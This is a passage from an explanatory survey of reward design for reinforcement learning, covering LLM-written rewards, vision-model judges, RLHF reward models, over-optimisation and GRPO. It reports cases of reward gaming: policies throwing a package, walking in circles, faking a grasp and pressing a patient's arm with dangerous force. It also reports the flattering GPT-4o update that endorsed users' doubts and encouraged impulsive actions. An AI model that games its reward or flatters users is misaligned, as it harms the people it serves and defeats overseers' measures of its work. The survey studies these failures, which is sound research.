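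Each side had an advantage in the comparison. The training algorithm's settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' designers had chosen settings that worked well with them. Booth and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can matter a great deal. But Eureka could use the task metric itself to choose among 400 policies, and the human designers probably tried far fewer versions of their rewards.

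When Ma and colleagues removed the record of individual reward terms and gave the model only the task score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. When they started the search from a human-designed reward, the result beat both that reward and Eureka's usual one on the tasks they tested. They suspect that people are good at picking the relevant quantities but worse at combining them, which fits the mistakes people made in the Hungry Thirsty study.

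Eureka ranks its candidate rewards with a task metric that somebody has to supply. In one experiment, the team replaced the metric with a person who watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to fix. The resulting policy ran slightly slower than the original. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two still preferred it, so the original metric had left out something that people could recognise by watching.

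### Adding a vision model

Asking a person to watch every policy would use up much of the time that automation saves. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instead use a model that can interpret both images and text. Their program, RDA, first splits the instruction into subtasks. After training a policy on each candidate reward, it records several attempts, and the model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, then uses the explanations to revise the reward's code and the list of subtasks.

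One task was to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a goal. An early policy got the package there by leaning on it with its torso. The model scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 and noted the weak hand contact. It then rewrote the reward for moving the package, multiplying it by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. Pushing with one hand now earns nothing for movement, whereas multiplying by the average would still give some reward. Over the search, the policy's alignment score, which measures how well it follows the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka's policy, which threw the package to the goal, scored 0.28, although the benchmark's own test counts the throw as a success.

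Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four longer tasks for a humanoid robot. They used the same language model and computing budget for RDA and Eureka.

| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

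The human rewards did badly on the humanoid tasks by either measure, so automation clearly helped there. The alignment gap between RDA and Eureka is harder to interpret. RDA chose its rewards using a vision model's evaluations of the videos, and another vision model, GPT-4.1, gave the alignment scores, so RDA had an advantage. There were also only four humanoid tasks, with three training runs each. Still, throwing a package is visibly different from pushing it, and the success rate didn't distinguish between them.

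On two of the tasks, the team added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time. Starting each policy from the best earlier one raised average alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35, while adding the visual analysis raised it to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks then added little to alignment but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0. Subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

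In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Sony's researchers used a similar method for their racing game. A vision model described pairs of clips, a language model picked the better driver in each pair, and a person could comment on the overall winner. The method produced superhuman racing agents from a text description. It also handled requests that no expert had written a reward for, such as racing in reverse or drifting as much as possible.

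### Six methods under the same conditions

By 2026 there were more than a dozen methods for having language models write and revise rewards, each tested with its own language model, training setup and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilt 14 of them in a shared framework called BIRD and compared six. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

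| Method | Main difference from Eureka |
|---|---|
| R\* | Swaps terms between rewards and fits their numbers separately |
| RF-Agent | Keeps a tree of past rewards and can return to an earlier branch |
| REvolve | Develops several separate groups of rewards instead of one winner |
| CARD | Tests one reward per round, after checking it against stored attempts |
| RDA | Ranks rewards by video instead of by the task metric |

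The 21 tasks came from four benchmarks: MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies), Meta-World (a robot arm), Assistax (robots that care for patients) and HumanoidBench. REvolve had the best average on each of the first three, and RDA had the best on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains. The team attributes this to the fact that most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the model mainly adjusts the weights. The rewards also didn't move closer to the ones that came with the benchmarks. On Meta-World, the distance between the two, measured in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, fell significantly over five rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. A reward's distance from the benchmark's version had almost no relation to how well its policy did. In Singh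 and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst world, too, the best reward to train on differed from the measure of success.

The team then took 30 design choices, from published methods and their own ideas, and switched each one on separately across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end
- giving the model a summary of the results
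- ranking rewards by whether the policy succeeded at the task
- letting the model see its last four exchanges

Including tips on reward engineering or the simulator's source code made no clear difference. With 30 choices tested, one of the four successes could easily be luck. Some of the other 26 choices may have real effects that are too small to detect with nine tasks.

A longer memory may matter more on tasks that need a particular style of movement. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that stores every reward it has tried, with its results, and can return to any of them. On three walking styles, such as a sideways crab crawl, removing this memory cut average accuracy from 51% to 11%. However, these figures come from repeated tests of one selected policy per task, not repeated searches, so a few lucky or unlucky searches could explain much of the gap.

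The BIRD team developed two simple methods of its own by starting with RDA and trying 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks, most with a reduced budget. The last variation, ERA-U, beat RDA's success rate on those tasks by 21 percentage points. Its five additions include describing each reward's purpose before coding it, showing the judge numbers from the simulator, and replacing the current best reward only when a new one beats it. The second method, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's score instead of by video. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the team excluded the four tasks used for development, where trying so many variations could have led to overfitting.

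### High scores for strange movement

Two of the researchers then rated 257 video clips, without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it moved as they would expect. The match between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores, measured by rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), depended heavily on the type of task:

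| Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, 70 of the raters' 73 ratings for natural movement were the lowest possible, and even the highest-scoring policies looked unnatural to them. The robots flailed as they walked and crawled. Across all the tasks, the two raters agreed less about natural movement than about completion, but they agreed almost completely about these gaits and gave every one of those ratings with high confidence.

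A more worrying case came from the Assistax benchmark, where one task is to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward includes terms for contact force, but they didn't prevent this. The same policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward designed to reflect patients' preferences.

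### What video leaves out

Such behaviour can be hard for a vision model to catch. The model caught the robot leaning on the package because the hand's position was visible, but the force a hand applies usually isn't. In the BIRD experiments, the judge saw 20 frames from each attempt. On a 1,000-step task that is one frame every 50 steps, so a brief spike in force could fall between two frames. Even a frame taken at the right moment may look the same whether the tool is resting on the arm or crushing it. Speed is also difficult to judge, because the judge has to work it out from how far the robot moved between frames.

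*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also compares the vision model's ratings and human ratings with the benchmark scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings differed from the scores by about 0.23 on average, for poor and good policies alike. The vision model's ratings were about as close as the human ones for poor policies, but differed from the scores by about 0.42 for the best ones. The benchmark overrates some bad gaits, which could explain some of that difference, but this should have affected the human ratings too. If the vision model is worst at comparing good policies, a search that relies on it will have trouble improving a policy that is already fairly good.

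*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found the same weakness when it tested 13 vision-based judges on whether robots had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts. Each judge's score was the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it identified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.77, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts. When the evidence was unclear, the judges tended to label the attempt a success.

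That bias is dangerous in a search because the search will favour any policy that looks successful from the camera's position. Errors also occur in the other direction. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a vision model designed for robotics that gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to open a drawer, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it.

One remedy, used in ERA-U, is to give the judge measurements as well as pictures. RDA's judge also cited hand-contact values when it criticised the push. A judge given measurements can still be wrong. Sadikoglu and colleagues had three vision models rate a four-legged robot that was supposed to trot, using video from three angles and facts from the simulator. One method's policy averaged 3.94 out of 5, although its measured accuracy, which covers balance, speed, smoothness and leg coordination, was 0%. For pacing, another gait, the same method averaged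 4.17 with an accuracy of about 7%.

Human viewers provide a useful check, though their preferences may be weak. On three other movements, people preferred the policies from Sadikoglu and colleagues' search to those from competing methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

### When the written reward is wrong

Some failures come from the reward code itself. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines rewards for small grid worlds, including DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. If reaching the goal is worth 1 point, 50 steps in any direction are worth as much. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Other rewards had errors about how the simulator works, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

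With the ordinary sparse reward, agents solved DoorKey 2.3% of the time. When a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the reward in a single attempt, the success rate rose to 58.3% on average, but it varied greatly between attempts. Letting the model revise the reward up to three times, with warnings about common faults, raised the rate to 97.6%.

It looks as if revision made the difference, but the model had also received better instructions. The researchers ran a fairer test in which the first attempt already had a full description of the simulator and the same warnings. They tried three language models on DoorKey and on KeyCorridor, another grid task, with ten training runs each:

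| Model | DoorKey, first attempt | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 95% | 52% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 99.9% | 84% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 63% | 78% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Revision may still help, since five of the six averages rose, but clear instructions at the start account for a good part of the original gain. BIRD's experiments suggest that revision is worthwhile on harder tasks. With a budget of 16 candidates, writing them all at once did about as well as revising over several rounds on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, which were harder to solve, writing them all at once did worst.

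Automatic diagnosis can also damage a good reward. The program in the grid-world study warned of reward hacking when an agent had a high return and a low success rate. A running task and a hopping task had no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and gave the warning every time. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. On the hopping task, agents reached a return of 525 with the revised rewards, compared with 882 with the simulator's own reward and the same total number of attempts.

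Even a sound test of candidate rewards can pick the wrong one if it is run too early in training. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared the results. When the policy was weak, the ranking was unstable or favoured a reward that gave plenty of guidance. Once the policy had improved, a reward closer to the real task ranked higher.

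They then trained a robot arm briefly on the guiding reward before switching to the stricter one. Over eight runs, its peak success score averaged 0.39, compared with 0.22 when it trained on the stricter reward throughout, and its final score averaged 0.16, compared with 0.02. Doubling the length of the first stage eliminated most of the gain in peak score. Results varied widely between runs, but the same order of training also worked for the fusion reactor's harder task. A search that trains each candidate only briefly, from scratch, may therefore discard the reward that would work best in the later stage of training.

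### What people still have to supply

Automation saves most of the labour of writing and revising rewards. The main BIRD experiments used 2.2 billion tokens over about 1,500 searches, or roughly 1.5 million per search. At $15 per million tokens, a search costs about $22 and covers 40 rewards, including the judging. An engineer would have to write and assess all 40 in well under an hour to match that cost.

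Having language models write and revise rewards does not reduce the number of training runs, and may increase it. On HumanoidBench, each search took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which most research groups could manage. But if a robot's policy takes weeks to train, five rounds would take months, even with eight machines working in parallel.

*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) identifies this as the main drawback of Eureka and RDA, and describes later methods that test rewards with evidence that takes less computation to gather, or search a narrower range of rewards. CARD, for example, skips training when a new reward fails to score stored successes above stored failures. In BIRD, it used about a tenth as many training steps as the other methods and did worse, though by less than the difference in training might suggest. Such checks can also be too easy to pass. While developing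 ERA-U, the team tested whether each reward favoured an expert's attempts over random movement, and the test rejected none of about 600 candidates.

Coding agents are now taking over other parts of the project as well as the reward. HARBOR, one of the systems covered in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), uses a team of agents to set up simulations, design rewards and tune training. This could help with the problem Park and colleagues identified, that a better reward is sometimes useless until someone also changes another part of the environment.

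*ENPIRE* (2026) applies the idea to real robots. Before the coding agents start improving a policy, humans still have to help them build a way to reset the scene, safety limits and an automatic test of success. The agents can then work alone, and their policies succeed 99% of the time on delicate tasks such as organising a box of pins. *ENPIRE* treats this setup as one-time work that supports everything the agents try afterwards. That is fair as long as the test measures success correctly, since otherwise the agents will spend all that time working towards the wrong goal.

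People also have to check that the test still works during the search. In the BIRD study, the vision model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips. They also found mistakes in some task descriptions.

A better language model would make fewer coding errors and might limit the force on a patient's arm without being told to. But the search keeps whichever candidate reward scores highest. If the score gives force too little weight, a candidate with a sensible limit can lose to one that produces harder scratching, and training more candidates makes this more likely.

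## Inferring the reward from people's choices

An automated search can write hundreds of rewards, but someone has to supply the score it uses to rank them. People often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to express it as a number. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the reward from people's choices, either by asking people to compare behaviours or by treating a reward someone has written as evidence of what that person meant.

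### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. They used these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how good people will find a behaviour, and trained the robot's policy with the model's output as the reward. They collected comparisons while training the reward model and the policy, so the contractors were always comparing fairly recent behaviour.

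The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) is the total reward for behaviour A, and P(A over B) is the chance that a person prefers A to B. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

| Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) | Chance that a person prefers A |
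|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gives A a reward 3 higher than B's, the loss is about 0.05 if the person picks A and about 3.05 if they pick B, so a careless click can have a large effect. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%. Muslimani and colleagues instead used a loss with an upper limit, which did at least as well as the usual loss on three standard tasks.

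The formula also assumes that people's choices fit on a single scale. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% should prefer A to C. But people may judge A against C by a different quality and prefer A only 60% of the time. No set of three rewards can then match all three percentages, so training produces rewards that fit them only approximately.

The method can take little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons take less than an hour. With about an hour of feedback, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for.

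### What comparisons leave undecided

Adding 100 to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, so comparisons can't show where zero is. This matters for a robot whose attempts vary in length, though not for a language model that gets one reward per answer. Two clips of equal length give the same comparison whether every step adds a point or subtracts one, but a robot that gains a point per step will prolong the attempt, while one that loses a point may drive into a wall to end it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero, a convention that didn't come from the contractors' comparisons.

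The size of a gap reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose 95% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and 95% prefer an answer that gives the correct dose of a medicine. The gap is about 3 in both cases. A designer who wants the dose to matter a thousand times as much has to add that judgement separately.

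A learned reward therefore still needs a weight when it is combined with anything else. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a set of models that preceded ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each request, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The final training objective was the sum of the reward model's score, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a bonus for still predicting ordinary text well. The team included the bonus because training on the reward alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests. The comparisons determined only the score, so the team had to choose the weights for the penalty and the bonus.

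Even so, raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### The penalty for drifting

The penalty lowers the reward for an answer that the policy now gives more often than the starting model did:

score = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and β is the weight of the penalty. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

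*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The penalty keeps the policy from giving the same kind of answer every time, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its predictions are most reliable.

The best possible policy under this score gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). This makes it possible to calculate what the size of β trades off:

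| β | Share going to the better of two equally common answers, reward gap 1 | Reward gap at which an answer once 1,000 times rarer becomes equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.7 |

At β = 1, the policy chooses between two equally common answers in the same proportions as the raters would. At β = 0.1, it nearly always gives the better one, but a modest advantage is also enough to make a very rare answer common. This helps if the rare answer is excellent but does harm if the reward model has overrated it.

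A large β can also make a policy worse. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already steering a policy away from reward hacking. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards the starting model's behaviour, and its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only to the extent that the starting model behaves better than the model that training would produce without the penalty.

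### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the penalty by training several policies, each with a different β, to summarise Reddit posts. Raters then compared the results with summaries written by people. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. Further training caused *over-optimisation*, in which the summaries got worse while their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

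The reward model also undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it, a flaw that a policy could exploit. When someone made such an edit, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Measuring the whole curve this way would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised answers against the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

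They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, produces n answers to a request and keeps the one with the highest score from the smaller reward model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

In each case, a describes the early gains and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, so a policy trained for long enough can lose everything it gained.

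Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher score but did not over-optimise noticeably more.

In these experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had drifted, and changing β didn't improve the score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that how a policy drifts does matter. It compares using a lower β to periodically resetting the penalty's starting model to the current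 policy. In theory, both methods should give the same result. They reached similar scores from the reward model, but resetting gave significantly higher true reward.

A developer without a gold model can't see the peak, because the training score keeps rising past it. The developer needs new judgements from people to know when to stop training.

The rise and fall also occurs in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rewards based on written marking criteria. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a language model trained with a helpfulness reward model earned higher scores while getting worse at complex reasoning.

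However, an imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Such a model still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting the one it scores highest does no harm. Errors are harmful when they favour particular kinds of answer, such as long ones.

### More comparisons and more rounds

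One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and start another round. Under Gao and colleagues' curve, k rounds add a gain proportional to log k for the same total drift, so the second round should help more than twice as much as the fourth.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but remained in every version they tried, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

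Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far the designer lets the policy drift, measured in KL divergence. Allowing more drift helps while K is smaller than log M. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy, and extra drift risks over-optimisation. The practical advice is to let K grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of drift.

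They tested how the formula depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely. If the gain is simply proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward models about as well, and would roughly double the gain over the same range. Either way, each additional comparison a developer pays for adds less than the one before.

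The gold model's choices were noise-free in the main tests. When Aouad and colleagues added random errors that reversed about a third of these choices, the fit was only slightly worse. But they did not use human raters or train a policy, so the rule for choosing K still needs a realistic test.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A reward that combines several learned signals can go wrong, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. On 24 April, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

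OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

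A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Two teams each propose moving 20% of the total weight from the main signal to user feedback:

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 20% (either change alone) | 0.88 | 0.74 |
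| 40% (both changes) | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Each change passes when tested alone, but the two together reverse the ranking. OpenAI has not published its real weights and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the actual cause may have been more complicated.

The tests before release also missed the problem. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the model because of the users' response. That response was weak evidence because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings.

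By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for flattery and treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics are good.

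### Treating the written reward as evidence

Comparisons replace the hand-written reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, keep it but don't take it literally. They assume, as He and Dragan later did in their search for difficult driving scenes, that the written reward probably works well in the situations the designer had in mind. It may be meaningless elsewhere. The robot therefore works backwards from the written reward to the ones the designer may have intended:

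P(w\* | w) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β w\*·φ(w)) / Z(w\*)

The written reward has weights w, and the intended one has unknown weights w\*. φ(w) lists how much of each feature, such as squares of grass crossed, the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in the training environment, so w\*·φ(w) is how good that behaviour is under the intended reward. P(w\*) is how plausible the weights w\* seemed beforehand, and β is now the designer's reliability. Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate w\* doesn't become more probable just because it rates all behaviour highly.

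Suppose a designer trains a robot on a map with dirt and grass. The written reward is −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. The robot can reach its target over six squares of dirt or four of grass, and it takes the dirt because the total reward is −6 instead of −12.

If the designer meant grass to carry a penalty of only 1, the grass route would have been better and the written reward produced the wrong behaviour. Suppose β = 1 and there are only two possible written rewards, one leading to each route. A designer would write the reward that leads to the dirt route with a probability of 99.8% if the intended penalty for grass is 3, and 12% if it is 1. If the robot considered both penalties equally likely beforehand, it should now be 89% sure that the intended penalty is 3.

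Now the robot meets lava, which the written reward doesn't mention and so values at 0. There was no lava on the training map, so the designer's choice contains no information about it. If a square of lava was equally likely to be worth −100 or +100 before, it still is. The robot can take a short route with two squares of dirt and two of lava, or go round over eight squares of dirt:

| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
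|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | −2 | −8 |
| −100 | −202 | −8 |
| +100 | 198 | −8 |
| Average of −100 and +100 | −2 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the written reward drives into the lava, and so does one that maximizes the average of the rewards it considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case across those rewards, which is the longer route around the lava.

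They tested this on small simulated maps where lava appeared only after training. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a sensor for each type of ground. It also largely avoided lava in a harder version, where it had only raw readings and no information that lava existed. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because that program sometimes classified lava as the target.

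The same caution would have led the robot to go round the unfamiliar squares even if they had been gold worth 100 points each, giving up 206 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursues that idea.

The method also requires a lot of computation, as He and Dragan's did, because Z(w\*) depends on the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer might have written. The experiments used approximations and represented rewards as weighted sums of features. If the true reward isn't among the candidates, the method can't find it.

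*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the same kind of inference to make the designer's job easier. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The program then combines these rewards, on the assumption that the designer's errors in different environments are unrelated.

### Raters, instructions and assumptions about people

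The robot experiments needed only hours of human time, but judging text takes longer. Raters spent thousands of hours producing training data for Stiennon and colleagues, who also spent a significant amount of their own time on it. The researchers released 64,832 comparisons and found that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

Stiennon and colleagues spent much of their time making sure that raters judged the right thing. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. The team therefore wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave raters regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

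Such instructions help set the trade-off between goals, as weights do in a hand-written reward. Ouyang and colleagues' raters had to judge answers to potentially harmful requests, where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. The team prioritized helpfulness during training, but for the final evaluation it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because it really cared about those. The reward model therefore learned a different trade-off from the one the team used to judge the result.

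The learned reward also depends on who the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and pairs of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A reward model trained on some of the raters predicted their choices 72.4% of the time and the other raters' choices 69.6% of the time, so it had learned more than individual quirks. But all the raters had passed the same test, and the team acknowledges that the model reflects the preferences of its raters and researchers, not of people in general.

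Raters can also be wrong about what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Their own experiments could not detect this kind of error, because they treated the gold model's judgement as the truth.

Inverse reward design needs no raters, but it relies on the designer having written a reward that works in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled designers' mistakes as random and left systematic mistakes to later work. The practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty study made a systematic mistake when they scored each state separately. If participant P25's reward were assumed to work in training, the inferred goal would probably be an agent that stays at the water and drinks forever.

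## Tests and rubrics as rewards for language models

A program can grade some tasks without human judgment. For example, it can compare a maths answer with the known one, or run code to see whether it works. For such tasks, a developer can use an automatic grader instead of a reward model trained on human comparisons. This removes the influence of raters' habits, but any mistake in the grader affects what the model learns.

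### How a score changes the model

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms used for robots to a language model. The state is the request plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. The reward is usually zero until the attempt ends. Developers commonly set the discount factor to 1, so a correct answer is worth as much after 100,000 tokens as after 100.

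The model attempts the same task many times, for example 64. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The grader scores every attempt, and the training algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the formula used by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most common algorithms:

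advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes the tokens in an attempt more likely in the same context if the attempt has a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. A larger advantage means a larger change, up to a limit that keeps a single update from moving the model too far.

Suppose one attempt in 64 succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The mean is about 0.016 and the standard deviation about 0.124. The success has an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so the one success counts for as much as the 63 failures together. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores.

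Multiplying all the scores by ten, or adding five to them, doesn't change the advantages, so small differences can matter as much as large ones. If half the group scores 0.80 and the other half 0.81, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in a wrong approach the model tried before it found the answer. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as it would be in one of 1,000. This could teach a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. DAPO, a later version of GRPO that Li and colleagues describe, gives all the tokens in a group equal weight.

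### Matching tasks to the model

A group teaches something only if it contains both a success and a failure. The chance of this depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Success rate | Chance that 64 attempts include both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 3% | 86% |
| 50% or 70% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 47% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer has to run about 16 groups to get one that is useful. Consistent with this, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

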